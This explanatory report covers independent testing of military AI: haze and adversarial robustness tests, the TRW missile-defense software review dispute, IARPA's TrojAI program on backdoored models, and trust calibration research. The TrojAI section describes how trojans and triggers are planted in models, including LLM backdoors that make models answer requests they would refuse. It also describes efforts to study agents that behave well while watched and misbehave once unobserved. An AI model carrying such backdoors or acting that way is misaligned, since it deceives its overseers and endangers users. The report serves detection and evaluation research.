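1. **Choose the requirements.** The office decides that the model must be right at least 90% of the time in clear air, and at least 80% of the time in haze that halves the contrast. It has to do this before seeing any results, or it may be tempted to set the bar wherever the model happens to land.
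2. **Choose the images.** Testers collect and label 1,000 pictures that the developer did not use in training.
3. **Measure the starting point.** The model classifies the unaltered pictures. If it fails here, there is little reason to go on.
4. **Perturb the images.** Software adds haze to every picture at several levels of severity. The labels stay the same, because a truck in haze is still a truck.
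5. **Measure accuracy at each level.** If *f* is the model, *T*ₛ adds haze of severity *s*, and picture *x*ᵢ has the correct label *y*ᵢ, then accuracy at that severity is the share of the *N* pictures for which *f*(*T*ₛ(*x*ᵢ)) = *y*ᵢ.
6. **Compare the curve with the requirements.** Testers plot accuracy against severity and look for the point where the model drops below the bar.

With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

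| Contrast lost to haze | Accuracy | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 90% |
| 25% | 91% | none set |
| 50% | 78% | 80% |
| 75% | 52% | none set |

The model seems to fail at 50%, but only by two points. With 1,000 pictures, the 95% margin of error on a score of 78% is about plus or minus 2.6 points, so the model's true accuracy could be just above the required 80%. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 6,600 pictures. The curve still shows that accuracy drops sharply somewhere between 25% and 50%, and the office could tell crews not to rely on the model beyond that point.

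Testers would also need some photographs taken in real haze. They can produce simulated haze easily and control it exactly, but a model that handles it may still fail on real haze.

An enemy, unlike haze, can target a model's weaknesses, so software for *adversarial* testing searches for the most damaging change it can make to a picture within a limit. If δ is the change and ε is the largest size allowed, the software looks for the δ that makes the model's error as large as possible. Testers use ε as the measure of severity and plot accuracy against it as before. In *Technologies for Reliable AI Test and Evaluation*, Hamilton, Botkin and five colleagues, all at Lincoln, name vulnerability to such attacks as one of the challenges to using AI safely and reliably. A model can do well in haze and very badly under attack, so an office that expects enemy interference needs both tests.

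### Public code and private results

CDAO's slides from February 2024 mark the rAI Toolbox as open source, but not the jatic toolbox. Documentation for the jatic toolbox's successor is now on a public website, and the slides carry distribution statement A. A student could therefore run the haze test at home on a public model and public pictures, and check that the code calculates accuracy correctly.

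The office running the test supplies the model, the pictures and the requirements, and can do everything on its own closed network. Any of these inputs may be restricted, as may the scores. None of this appears on Lincoln's public code pages, so an outsider can inspect the test software without learning what it measured. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory has dealt with part of this problem by scoring detection software on models that the software's developers never see.

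A common format, which Lincoln's scientists lacked in 1998, would still help a second team with the right clearances load the same parts and repeat the test.

### Telling a warhead from a balloon

A missile can release balloons and other decoys along with its warhead. In the 1990s the Pentagon was developing a "kill vehicle" that would pick out the warhead in space and crash into it. Boeing led one of the competing designs, and its subcontractor TRW wrote the software for choosing the target. The software was a statistical classifier that relied on physical predictions, unlike a modern image model, which learns from examples.

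The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, described the software in two 2002 reports with the same main title, *Missile Defense*. The report written for Representative Edward Markey concentrates on the flight test. The one written for Senator Charles Grassley and Representative Howard Berman also covers the lawsuit and the choice of reviewers.

An infrared sensor recorded each object's brightness over time. TRW's program reduced each signal to a few numbers, called features, and compared them with the features it expected from a warhead and from each kind of decoy. It then ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead. The expected values, or reference data, came from 1,000 simulations of how the objects should look. With two features, the results for each object form a cloud of points, which analysts drew as an ellipse. If two ellipses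 overlap too much, the program can't tell the objects apart.

An example with one feature shows how much the result depends on the reference data. Suppose a warhead should score 10 and a balloon 14, both with a normal spread and a standard deviation of 1. A reading of 11 is one standard deviation from the warhead's value and three from the balloon's, so it is e^((3² − 1²)/2) = e⁴, or about 55, times as likely to come from a warhead. But a half-inflated balloon might also score 11, and the program would calculate the same ratio for it. If the true spread were 2.5 times as wide, a reading of 11 would be only about twice as likely to come from a warhead.

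On June 24, 1997, a rocket carried Boeing's sensor into space to observe a mock warhead and eight or nine decoys (official counts differ). The flight was not an intercept attempt. TRW later ran its software on the recorded signals and reported that the software had picked out the mock warhead from the decoys.

During the flight, the sensor never cooled to its intended temperature, and a noisy power supply made it detect objects that were not there. The false alarm rate was more than 200 times Boeing's own limit. One balloon inflated only partly.

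By then TRW was already in court. Nira Schwartz, an engineer there, had told the company in February 1996 that an extended Kalman filter it planned to add to the software could not extract the features it was supposed to. TRW fired her in March, and in April she sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a contractor on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. She later added the charge that TRW had misrepresented the results of the 1997 flight.

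### What the reviewers asked for and got

The Justice Department asked the Pentagon's criminal investigators to look into the charges before it decided whether to join the suit. Nichols Research, a support contractor, had found that the software met Boeing's requirements in nearly all of its simulated cases. But Nichols was helping to oversee the same project, and the lead investigator doubted that it could be objective.

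The missile defense office then turned to the Phase One Engineering Team, a standing arrangement for borrowing scientists from FFRDCs. The team's director picked three centers, which supplied five reviewers: two from Lincoln, two from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and one from the Aerospace Corporation. GAO found that officials relied on FFRDC rules and the centers' agreements with their sponsors for assurance that the reviewers would be independent. Scientific associations told GAO that there were other ways to choose a panel, but program officials said these would probably have taken longer and might have cost more.

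The office asked the reviewers to check the software's scientific principles and its performance on the 1997 data and, if possible, to predict how it would do on a later flight. It later asked them to look at the Kalman filter too. They were given two months but took six, according to the Pentagon's eventual inquiry, *Investigation of Alleged Research Misconduct by Lincoln Laboratory Members* (Godfrey, 2007). Ming-Jer Tsai of Lincoln led the technical work, and Charles Meins was the other Lincoln author.

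The reviewers received 17 of the roughly 60 seconds of recorded signals, which Boeing and then TRW had already processed, and 200 of TRW's 1,000 simulations. They wrote their own version of the software's main functions, extracted two features from each signal, and ranked the objects. Their results essentially matched TRW's.

This did check TRW's arithmetic, but it could not have caught a mistake in the signals or simulations TRW supplied, because both calculations used them as inputs.

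The secret report of January 25, 1999, called the software well designed and said it worked properly, needing only some refinement or redesign. It also called the software fragile, because performance could fall sharply if the reference data did not closely match what the sensor detected, and good information about an enemy's decoys might not be available. A module for filling gaps in the signals could do more harm than good. The reviewers expected the software to pick the right target on the later flight if every object deployed as planned. In March 1999 the Justice Department decided not to join the suit, relying mainly on the Nichols and FFRDC reports.

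### What GAO found in 2002

GAO found that Boeing and TRW had told the project office about the flight's main results and problems, although it criticized the companies for using vague words such as "success" and "excellent". GAO also wrote that the reviewers "cannot be said to have definitively proved or disproved" TRW's claim, because they had neither processed the raw data nor produced their own reference data. One reviewer answered that Schwartz had not accused the contractors of tampering with the raw data or using unsuitable reference data, which is a fair defense of the review's scope but does not make its result any stronger.

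GAO also examined why TRW had used 17 seconds of data. The early signals were poor because the sensor's temperature was still changing. The reviewers said TRW had stopped using data when objects began to leave the sensor's view. GAO could not confirm this, and found that TRW had left out several seconds of data before that point. TRW later analyzed several more seconds, in which one decoy rose in the ranking but the mock warhead stayed first. GAO could not tell whether any of the data still left out were usable, or whether the mock warhead would have stayed first in them.

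Experts whom GAO hired from Utah State University concluded that the warm sensor had lost about 7% of its detection range, which was not extreme. They did not test whether it could still measure objects well enough to tell them apart. They noted that Lincoln Laboratory had analyzed the sensor's precision and found large errors, so at least some of the laboratory's work exposed the sensor's faults.

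GAO did not rerun the software either, because it lacked the engineers and computers. It also waited about four months for the missile defense office to release key documents. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's findings. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted*, the Pentagon and the contractors also called the report irrelevant because the department had by then chosen a different design.

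### Postol's charges and MIT's blocked investigation

Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and critic of missile defense, wrote to the White House in May 2000. He alleged that the simplest decoys could defeat the system, that the Pentagon and its contractors had tampered with data to hide this, and that the reviewers' analysis was faulty. The FBI investigated and reported in 2001 that it found no criminal fraud, only a scientific dispute about whether such a system could tell warheads from decoys.

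Postol also asked MIT to investigate the review as fraudulent, but it is not entirely clear whom he was accusing. MIT Technology Review (2002) reported that he had accused the review's authors. In April 2002, however, he wrote to MIT's fact-finder that he had not accused the two Lincoln authors of misconduct. He wrote that he was disputing the accuracy of their findings and wanted the laboratory's managers to explain why they had not warned federal investigators.

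The fact-finder was Edward Crawley, an MIT professor of aeronautics with a security clearance. In his first draft, he concluded that a full investigation was unnecessary. Postol objected at length, and Crawley changed his recommendation. Government Executive's *University investigates possible missile defense study cover-up* (2003) soon made the reversal public. Crawley did not find that anyone had committed misconduct. He listed six questions he could not settle, including why the review did not mention the sensor's condition and why it used only part of the data.

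MIT proposed an investigation by outsiders with security clearances. In May 2003 the Missile Defense Agency refused to let them see the secret documents. It decided that they had no need to know, because their investigation was not essential to a classified contract or program. It also argued that GAO and the FBI had already found no fraud. MIT replied that neither had addressed Crawley's six questions. The agency then classified Crawley's report as secret.

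In *Report to the Provost*, an MIT committee (Canizares, Dinneen and colleagues, 2006) attributed the impasse more to Schwartz's lawsuit than to classification, which had not stopped Crawley from reading the secret review. In January 2003 the Pentagon had invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold secret evidence from a court, and the court dismissed her case. Officials then argued that they could hardly show MIT's investigators what they had refused to show a judge. The standoff lasted 33 months, and the committee put the total delay at more than three years.

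Postol maintained that MIT could have investigated using public information. Canizares and colleagues disagreed, partly because the accused scientists would have needed secret material to defend themselves. In The Tech (2008), MIT's student newspaper, Postol accused former MIT president Charles Vest of failing to tell a senator that Crawley's findings were unclassified and included evidence of likely fraud. The summary of Crawley's findings appeared in a public document in 2007, so at least that part could be released by then. The summary contains open questions but no finding of fraud.

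### The Pentagon's investigation

In 2006 the Pentagon finally gave the six questions to Brendan Godfrey, director of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. He and an adviser, the retired defense executive Norman Augustine, interviewed 49 people and reviewed more than 160 documents, many of them secret. Godfrey's employer, the Air Force, had been Lincoln's sponsor at the time of the review, and Augustine had served on MIT's board and disclosed past ties to several organizations in the case. But neither man worked for the Missile Defense Agency, and they had access to material that MIT's investigators could not see.

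This access showed that some of Postol's technical charges were wrong. He had worked from a draft of the review with the secret parts blacked out, including the scales on its graphs. He saw no sign of a regular oscillation in the warhead's signal and concluded that the Kalman filter could not have found one. Godfrey reports that the oscillation was there, but inside a larger spike, and that nobody could have told the two apart without the scales. An Air Force specialist also ran the reviewers' filter software and reproduced one of their graphs. The filter had no effect on the flight, because TRW had removed it from the software beforehand.

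Postol had also alleged that someone had removed a partly inflated balloon from the data because it looked too much like a warhead. Godfrey found that all the medium balloons were present. A different object, a small decoy too faint to track easily, was missing from the first analysis, and the contractors later restored it. Postol was right that an object was missing, but he was working from a censored document and misidentified it.

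On other points Godfrey sided partly with the critics:

- **The sensor.** He concluded that the review should have discussed the sensor's problems. Tsai and Meins answered that the report was for about ten people, that those involved already knew of the problems, and that the sensor's data were good enough anyway. Godfrey accepted all three points as true, but still considered the omission a flaw.
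- **The 17 seconds.** Air Force scientists found about seven more usable seconds, where some critics had claimed eleven. The software still ranked the warhead first, though one decoy's probability rose significantly near the end. The Lincoln authors replied that they had used the same span as TRW because they were checking TRW's analysis.
- **The summary.** He called the sentence praising the software "overly generous", while noting that the report listed several weaknesses immediately afterward.

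Godfrey found no research misconduct, which federal policy defines as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Honest error and differences of opinion do not count. A review could therefore be incomplete or wrong without involving misconduct, so the finding clears the scientists but does not validate TRW's software. Godfrey recommended dismissing the charges and publicly exonerating the two authors, who called his study "thorough and credible". MIT News announced that the allegations were unsubstantiated. Postol told The Tech (2007) that the report "basically verifies every allegation I have made".

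### What nobody reran

Both sides could cite the same document in support partly because one important calculation was never repeated. Several of the ellipses moved between TRW's first and second analyses, and the Pentagon's criminal investigator alleged that the contractor had changed them after the flight to make it look successful. TRW blamed its faulty gap-filling module. Godfrey found this mostly plausible, though he couldn't see why the fault would tilt some ellipses the way it did. Only new simulations could have settled the matter, and he considered them far beyond the scope of his investigation.

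A second change, in which all the ellipses shrank by a factor of about 2.5, was easier to resolve. The simulation results were identical in both versions, so TRW had drawn the first set at the wrong scale. An investigator with the data could settle the question with one comparison, which outsiders could not make.

TRW had also adjusted its predictions after the flight to allow for the actual cloud cover and sensor temperature. Godfrey thought this reasonable because he regarded the flight as an experiment. Such adjustments would have been much less acceptable in a test of a finished system, for the same reason that an AI developer should not tune a model on the pictures used to grade it. He therefore judged that the Pentagon and its contractors had gone too far in saying the flight demonstrated that the software could pick out a warhead.

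Whether Lincoln had a conflict of interest as reviewer is also unresolved. Subrata Ghoshroy, who had been GAO's technical adviser on its reports, alleged in 2005 that TRW's software was based on concepts from years of government-funded research at the laboratory. If so, Lincoln's reviewers were partly judging their own institution's ideas. Ghoshroy also accused GAO of suppressing evidence against the contractors, which GAO strongly denied. Godfrey's findings do not address the alleged conflict of interest.

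Evaluators of secret AI systems should preserve the raw data, simulations and code, and agree in advance on who outside the sponsoring office may rerun them. MAITE would make the rerun easier, but reviewers would still need permission to see the data. Publishing a censored report is a poor substitute. In this case, a determined critic was able to raise good questions from the report, but it didn't include enough information to answer them.

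A flight could have provided better evidence than any of these reviews. The 1999 report predicted that TRW's software would find the warhead on the program's third flight test, but Boeing, by then in charge of the whole system, chose Raytheon's kill vehicle. The October 1999 test used that vehicle and a single balloon as the decoy, so the prediction was never tested.

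## The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory: testing detectors of sabotaged AI models

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) was one of four testing partners in TrojAI, a research program on sabotaged AI models. The testers made the test material themselves and hid much of it from the teams whose software they were judging. By contrast, the scientists who reviewed TRW's software in 1998 worked from signals and simulations that the contractor had supplied.

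TrojAI was a program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA announced the program in February 2019, started work in 2020 and extended it in 2022. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account. Kristopher Reese managed the program, and his co-authors include both the testers and the people whose work they tested, so the report's scores deserve more weight than its praise for the program.

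### What a trojan is

A trojan, or backdoor, is a behavior that someone plants in an AI model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program that reads road signs. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to its training data, each labeled "speed limit sign". The program learns to read stop signs with yellow squares as speed limit signs, while still reading ordinary stop signs correctly. Anyone with a yellow sticker could then make a car that relied on the program drive through a stop sign.

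Ordinary testing would probably miss this, because a sabotaged model scores as well as a clean one on pictures without yellow squares. IARPA's web page *TrojAI* gives a military example in which a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their uniforms could treat anyone wearing a certain patch as a civilian.

TrojAI's researchers assumed that an agency receives a finished model from a supplier or a public website and cannot see how it was trained. Checking the training data is often impractical anyway, because developers collect so much of it from the web. A detector therefore has to examine the model itself and estimate the probability that it contains a trojan.

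### APL's part in the program

Besides APL, the testing partners were the government standards institute NIST, Carnegie Mellon's SEI and Sandia National Laboratories. The chip designer ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, the contractor Peraton and the research institute SRI International led the teams that built detectors.

NIST ran the test server and the public leaderboard. Reese and colleagues credit APL with a dashboard for comparing detectors and a study of clean models that detectors wrongly flagged. APL probably also built the sabotaged game-playing agents. Reese and colleagues attribute the agents only to "the evaluation team", but one of the triggers comes from earlier research by Chace Ashcraft, whom they list among APL's staff.

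In one of these games, an agent crosses a grid to reach a green square without stepping in lava. The testers sabotaged the agent by changing the reward it received in training. It normally earned points for reaching the green square, but if it had seen five lava squares in the shape of a cross, it earned points for stepping into that lava instead. An attacker could use such a trigger without hacking the agent's sensors, because the pattern is part of the scene.

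The testers also tried to get agents to develop a "treacherous turn" on their own, in which an agent behaves well while someone is watching and misbehaves once nobody can stop it. Ordinary training in their simple games did not produce one, though the testers could easily plant one.

### Hidden models on a closed server

For each round, the testers trained a large set of models, planted trojans in about half, and divided the full set into three groups. In the first round, in June 2020, they published 1,000 models, labeled clean or sabotaged, for the teams to practice on. They kept back 100 for the official test and another 100, the holdout set, for a later check. By the end of the program, they had produced 19,264 models across all rounds.

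A poorly trained model might misread stop signs even if no one had sabotaged it, so the testers trained the road-sign models in the first four rounds to more than 99% accuracy. They also put triggers on signs that the trojan was not meant to affect and labeled those signs correctly, so that the model would learn the intended rule rather than react to any sticker.

A team submitted its detector as a single file containing the code and everything needed to run it. NIST's server ran the detector on the hidden models in a virtual machine with no network connection, then returned scores and logs. Reese and colleagues explain that the testers did not send the hidden models to the teams because researchers might have examined suspicious models by hand, and the program was meant to produce detectors that worked automatically.

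A hidden test set can still leak information through its scores. Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours, so a team could make repeated small changes and keep those that raised its score. The holdout set guards against this. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reports that several teams met the first-round target on the holdout models too. In the fourth round, some detectors did better on the practice models than on the hidden ones, a sign that they had partly memorized the practice set. They did not do significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the teams had apparently not tuned their detectors to the test server's scores.

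The evaluators also used the holdout set to test combinations of several teams' detectors. The best combination clearly beat every individual detector on the first round's test models but came fourth on the holdout models.

### False alarms, misses and a score that teams could game

Suppose a detector examines 100 sabotaged models and 100 clean ones. It flags 90 of the sabotaged models, so its missed-detection rate is 10%. It also flags 12 of the clean models, a false-alarm rate of 12%.

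Half of the models in TrojAI were sabotaged, but an agency would probably meet far fewer. If it screened 1,000 models, ten of which had trojans, the same detector would at these rates catch nine and wrongly flag about 119. Only about one flagged model in 14 would be sabotaged. The detector could still be useful for choosing which models to examine more closely, but not for rejecting suppliers.

A detector gives each model a probability of being sabotaged, and the two error rates depend on where the user sets the cutoff. Flagging every model above 30% catches more trojans than flagging every model above 70%, but raises more false alarms. To compare detectors without choosing a cutoff, the testers used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen sabotaged model a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent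 to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

At first the program relied mainly on another measure, cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If a detector assigns a clean model a probability *p* of containing a trojan, the penalty is −ln(1 − *p*). A detector that assigns 90% incurs a penalty of 2.3, and one that assigns 99.9% incurs 6.9, although both misclassify the model. A detector that always assigns 50% incurs 0.69.

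APL's dashboard showed that in the round on malware hidden in PDF files, one team limited its detector to two answers, 0 and 0.92. This entry had the round's best cross-entropy, 0.147, with an AUC of 0.958. Another entry separated clean models from sabotaged ones better, with an AUC of 0.992, but its cross-entropy was worse, at 0.244. Teams were putting considerable effort into adjusting their stated confidence, which did little to help them find trojans. Partly because of this analysis, the program added measures such as AUC, which later became the main measure.

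### Which methods worked

Most of the successful detectors used one of two approaches. One, *weight analysis*, looks for unusual patterns in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer computes statistics on the weights, such as averages and extremes, for many models known to be clean or sabotaged, then trains a program to tell the two groups apart. This is usually quick, but it requires example models, and signs of sabotage are harder to detect in larger models.

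In *trigger inversion*, the detector works backward from the misbehavior. For the road-sign program, it would search for a small patch that makes many stop signs register as speed limit signs. If such a patch exists, the model may have a trojan. The search takes much more computation, and it can fail when the trigger is large or complicated, such as a color filter over the whole picture.

The table gives AUC scores that Reese and colleagues report for the two approaches, with a dash where their summary tables give no score. The trigger-inversion column has the best score in each round, and the weight-analysis column has the scores of the International Computer Science Institute's team.

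| Models tested | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Road-sign classifiers, five rounds, 2020–2022 | 0.86 to 0.93 | – |
| Text models, five rounds, 2021–2022 | 0.92 to 0.95 | – |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | – |
| PDF malware detectors, December 2022 | – | 0.99 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Game-playing agents, July and August 2023 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.99 and 0.95 |
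| Question-answering models, August 2023 | – | 0.95 |
| Android malware detectors, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network-traffic classifiers, February 2024 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | – |

Weight analysis did very well on the small malware and game models but much worse on the larger object detectors. Neither method did well on the network-traffic classifiers, which are meant to detect signs that an attacker is controlling infected computers.

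High scores in one round also did not carry over well to other rounds. The evaluators tested detectors from the second, third and fourth rounds on models from the other two. All three rounds used road signs, but ARM's detector, one of the best in the third round, did poorly on models from the second and fourth. One of the Peraton team's later detectors generalized better. An agency that buys a detector would therefore need to test it again on the kind of model it plans to screen.

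### Language models and weak trojans

The perfect score for language models comes from a test set of only 12 models. If six were sabotaged, a random ranking would put all six first only once in 924 tries, so guessing is unlikely to explain the score. But a detector that misses 39% of trojans would still catch all six about 5% of the time, so the score is weak evidence of how often the detector would miss a trojan in wider use.

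The test was also easier than it looked because the testers had trained the models to recognize exact phrases, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer". The training repeated the phrase so often that once a sabotaged model produced "mercury", it would add "laboratory thermometer".

BAIT, a detector published in 2025 by a team including Purdue University researchers, exploits a similar weakness. It searches for the planted response instead of the trigger, trying each item in the model's vocabulary as the start of a response and checking whether the model assigns unusually high probability to what follows. BAIT ranked first in the language-model round and had an average AUC of 0.98 on a larger collection of 125 models, compared with 0.61 for older search methods.

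Later in the program, the testers made more flexible trojans. One model answered the user's question correctly and then moved into an advertisement for an invented product. It could generate advertisements it had not seen in training, so a method like BAIT had no fixed response to find.

SEI's researchers instead tested detectors on trojans that do not always work. An attacker may not need a reliable trigger, since one that works 20% of the time has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten attempts. The researchers ran four detectors that had scored perfectly in the official test, this time on language models in which every trigger worked less than 95% of the time. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. Unreliable trojans were much less of a problem in an earlier round of question-answering models, where the median detector's AUC fell by less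 than 0.05.

Attackers are also no longer limited to fixed words as triggers. Reese and colleagues describe a 2025 method, developed by Keltin Grimes and other SEI researchers, that plants a trojan by editing a model's weights directly. The trigger can be a whole topic, such as computer science, and the trojan can make the model answer requests it would normally refuse. Searching for a single suspicious phrase is poorly suited to finding such a trojan.

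The largest model in TrojAI had 9 billion parameters, a small fraction of a frontier model's size. The program did not test reasoning models or AI agents based on language models. The paper's summary calls large language models a "security crisis" and describes traditional detection methods as obsolete for today's largest systems. This is hard to reconcile with its conclusion that the program "proved the capabilities" of its tools. The scores support the narrower claim that detectors can find many simple trojans in small and medium-sized models when the detectors' developers have had similar models to practice on.

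### Clean models that look sabotaged

APL investigated why detectors kept flagging some models that nobody had sabotaged. A model can learn a misleading shortcut from ordinary data. For example, a program that identifies buildings from the air may learn that soccer fields usually belong to schools. An army could then disguise a base by building a soccer field on it, without planting a trojan in the program.

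The laboratory took the clean models that most detectors had misjudged and looked for training settings they had in common. To see whether a pattern could be due to chance, it compared these models with 10,000 randomly chosen groups of the same size. In the fourth round, the misjudged models stood out for generally having had stronger adversarial training, in which developers harden a model by training it on deliberately altered inputs. In the fifth round, half of the misjudged models were trained on the same set of Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 possible sources.

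These patterns did not appear in every round, and APL did not establish what caused them. But they suggest a trade-off for agencies, since hardening a model against one kind of attack may make a trojan detector more likely to flag it.

In a related experiment, the evaluators designed patches to fool the road-sign models. Some of the patches for sabotaged models were rediscoveries of the planted triggers. The other patches worked about equally well on clean and sabotaged models, but less reliably than the planted triggers, which worked nearly every time. Natural weaknesses were therefore less reliable to exploit than trojans, though a detector could still confuse the two.

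### Removing a trojan

An agency may not want to throw away an expensive model because a detector has flagged it. In the program's last year, the testers added rounds in which teams tried to remove trojans without damaging the model. They measured success by *fidelity*:

(*A* − *A*′) / *A* × *C*′ / *C*

*A* is how often the trigger works before the repair, and *C* is the model's accuracy on normal inputs. *A*′ and *C*′ are the same figures afterward. If a repair cuts the trigger's success from 100% to 20% and lowers accuracy from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

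SRI's best method scored above 0.9 on road-sign classifiers. Language models were much harder. The best entry on a leaderboard from late 2024 scored 0.52, and triggers still worked about two-thirds of the time after repair. No method in the program was guaranteed to remove a trojan completely, so an agency that repaired a model would still need to limit what the model could do.

### Why the testers could not also compete

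Anyone who knows which triggers are in the hidden models can build a detector that looks for them. Even an honest team that designs both the detector and the test will tend to test for the kinds of sabotage it has already thought of. BAIT's developers, for instance, prepared 113 of the 125 models in their larger evaluation. The other 12, from TrojAI, are a small sample but better evidence of how well BAIT detects sabotage designed by others.

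None of the four testing partners led a team building detectors. APL's conflict-of-interest restrictions, mentioned on its *Partnerships* web page for potential sponsors, also gave it a formal reason to stay out of the competition. This does not show that only a university-affiliated center could have done the job, since NIST, a government agency, held the hidden models and ran the server. The program needed testers who could sabotage many kinds of AI and had no detector of their own to promote.

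Independent testers can still design a weak test, as the thermometer phrase shows. NIST publishes many of the models after a round ends, which gives outsiders a chance to notice such mistakes. It has also released models that the official rounds did not use, warning that this *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* collection may include poorly trained ones. Reese told SIGNAL Media that the program's teams had produced more than 150 publications and that outside researchers, including some at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, were using its data.

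### Testing work known from a contract notice

Much less is public about tests that defense offices may order from APL under its general contracts. In August 2025, DISA (2025), the Pentagon's information technology agency, announced a contract that lets the laboratory take up to $250 million in orders over five years. Defense agencies and the combatant commands, which direct US military operations, can use the contract to buy "unbiased systems assessments", among other services. The announcement also mentions autonomous systems and tools for resisting cyberattacks.

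A command that wanted an independent check of an AI system could probably order one from APL under this contract faster than it could arrange a new one. But the announcement does not mention AI by name or describe any specific test, so it does not show that defense offices have used the contract to test AI. The $250 million is a ceiling on orders, not money already spent, and it covers far more than testing.

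## The Software Engineering Institute: measuring trust and disclosing AI flaws

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University, another of TrojAI's testers, also studies the people who use AI systems. A detector's value depends partly on its users, who may ignore an accurate one or fail to question an inaccurate one. In 2023, SEI and its primary sponsor, the Pentagon's research and engineering office, launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to find ways of measuring whether troops rely on AI as much as its performance justifies.

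SEI also runs a service that receives private reports of flaws in software, including AI products. By default, the service makes the flaws public after 45 days, while SEI's trust research has no such deadline.

### Trusting a system the right amount

No established standards existed for testing or measuring calibrated trust in April 2024, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), a paper on trust questionnaires, traces the idea to earlier work by the researchers Lee and See, who used "trust calibration" for the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's trustworthiness. JFAC, a Defense Department group that works on software and hardware assurance, uses "trustworthiness" for how much trust a system deserves and "trustwillingness" for how much its user gives it.

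Suppose a drone's software labels 100 vehicles as friendly or hostile. It gets 76 of 80 right in daylight, but only 10 of 20 at dusk. The operator can check any label by hand, which takes three minutes and always gives the right answer.

| Operator | Behavior | Wrong labels accepted | Time spent checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-trusting | Accepts every label | 14 | None |
| Under-trusting | Checks every label | 0 | 5 hours |
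| Calibrated | Accepts daylight labels, checks dusk labels | 4 | 1 hour |

The software's average accuracy is 86%. An operator who knew only that figure would trust it 36 points too much at dusk and 9 points too little in daylight. Operators need the accuracy figure for each condition to calibrate their trust.

The right amount of checking also depends on the stakes. Four wrong labels may be tolerable in a traffic count, but they may be far too many if the labels determine what a weapon attacks. In that case, the operator who checks everything is being sensible.

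### Evidence from simulation to the field

On April 11, 2025, CaTE published a guidebook by Andrew Mellinger, Tyler Brooks, Christopher Fairfax and Daniel Justice on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning. Such weapons can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), an entry in an online research log, lists the guidebook's two main concerns as the system's trustworthiness and operators' trust in it. Companion guides cover designing systems for human-machine teams and planning tests of how people work with AI.

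The research office that sponsors CaTE also has its own, broader guidance, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). It covers a system from early simulation to use in the field, with the aim of accumulating evidence, because no single test can cover every situation an autonomous system might meet.

For an armed ground robot, the stages might go like this:

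1. **Simulation and early development.** Testers run the robot's software through thousands of invented scenes and look for conditions in which it fails. They also check the simulator against reality.
2. **Contractor and developmental testing.** The company and then government testers try the parts and the whole robot against its requirements. They can mix real soldiers with simulated robots, or real robots with simulated enemies. They also record what the robot detected and decided, because a robot that stopped in front of a civilian may have stopped for some other reason.
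3. **Operational testing.** Ordinary troops use the robot on realistic missions. Testers measure how well the soldiers and the robot perform together, including how often the soldiers overrule it and whether they are right to.
4. **Testing after acceptance.** Once the military has the robot, testers repeat the relevant tests as software, missions and enemies change.

The department recommends collecting the results in an assurance case, which JFAC defines as a structured set of arguments, backed by evidence, that certain claims are true. One claim might be that the robot will not fire outside a marked area. Simulations, range tests and an independent cutoff switch would each support that claim, and a reviewer could see which part of the argument was weakest. The guidebook also covers certification by task, so a commander might get approval to use the robot to guard a fence but not to clear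 a building.

Much of this resembles MITRE's assurance plans. But a weapon that moves and shoots is harder to test, and the Department of Defense lists several reasons. Requirements may be too vague to test, realistic data may be scarce, and nobody can be sure how an opaque AI component will behave in a situation that hasn't been tested. The department also set up a center to improve its measures of human-autonomy teaming, but two years later it acknowledged that they were "not yet comprehensive or mature".

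The autonomous systems guidebook excludes decision aids that do not physically act, such as a program that recommends targets to a planner, although over-trust in these could be just as deadly. An earlier Department of Defense guidebook, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), fills some of this gap by including calibrated trust among the areas that developers need to test early to avoid costly rework.

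### Asking soldiers about armed robots

The Army did much of CaTE's work on measuring operators' trust. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how a behavioral research laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey studied 114 soldiers, most of them infantry, at six events. The weapons in the study were small armed drones and four-legged robots.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
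|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned attacks without robots, then with those the Army might have in 2030 and 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Watched four drone systems, handled them and heard explanations of failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and armed robot |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Trained and fought mock battles by day and night over three weeks |
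| Engineering event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI mission-planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | Trained with a drone that dropped practice rounds or a robot that fired live ones |

The researchers based the virtual environment on the terrain and mistakes they had seen at earlier events. At several events, soldiers answered questions before training, after training and again after using the equipment. A single survey would not show how trust changes, since soldiers may trust a new weapon after a good sales talk and change their minds when it crashes.

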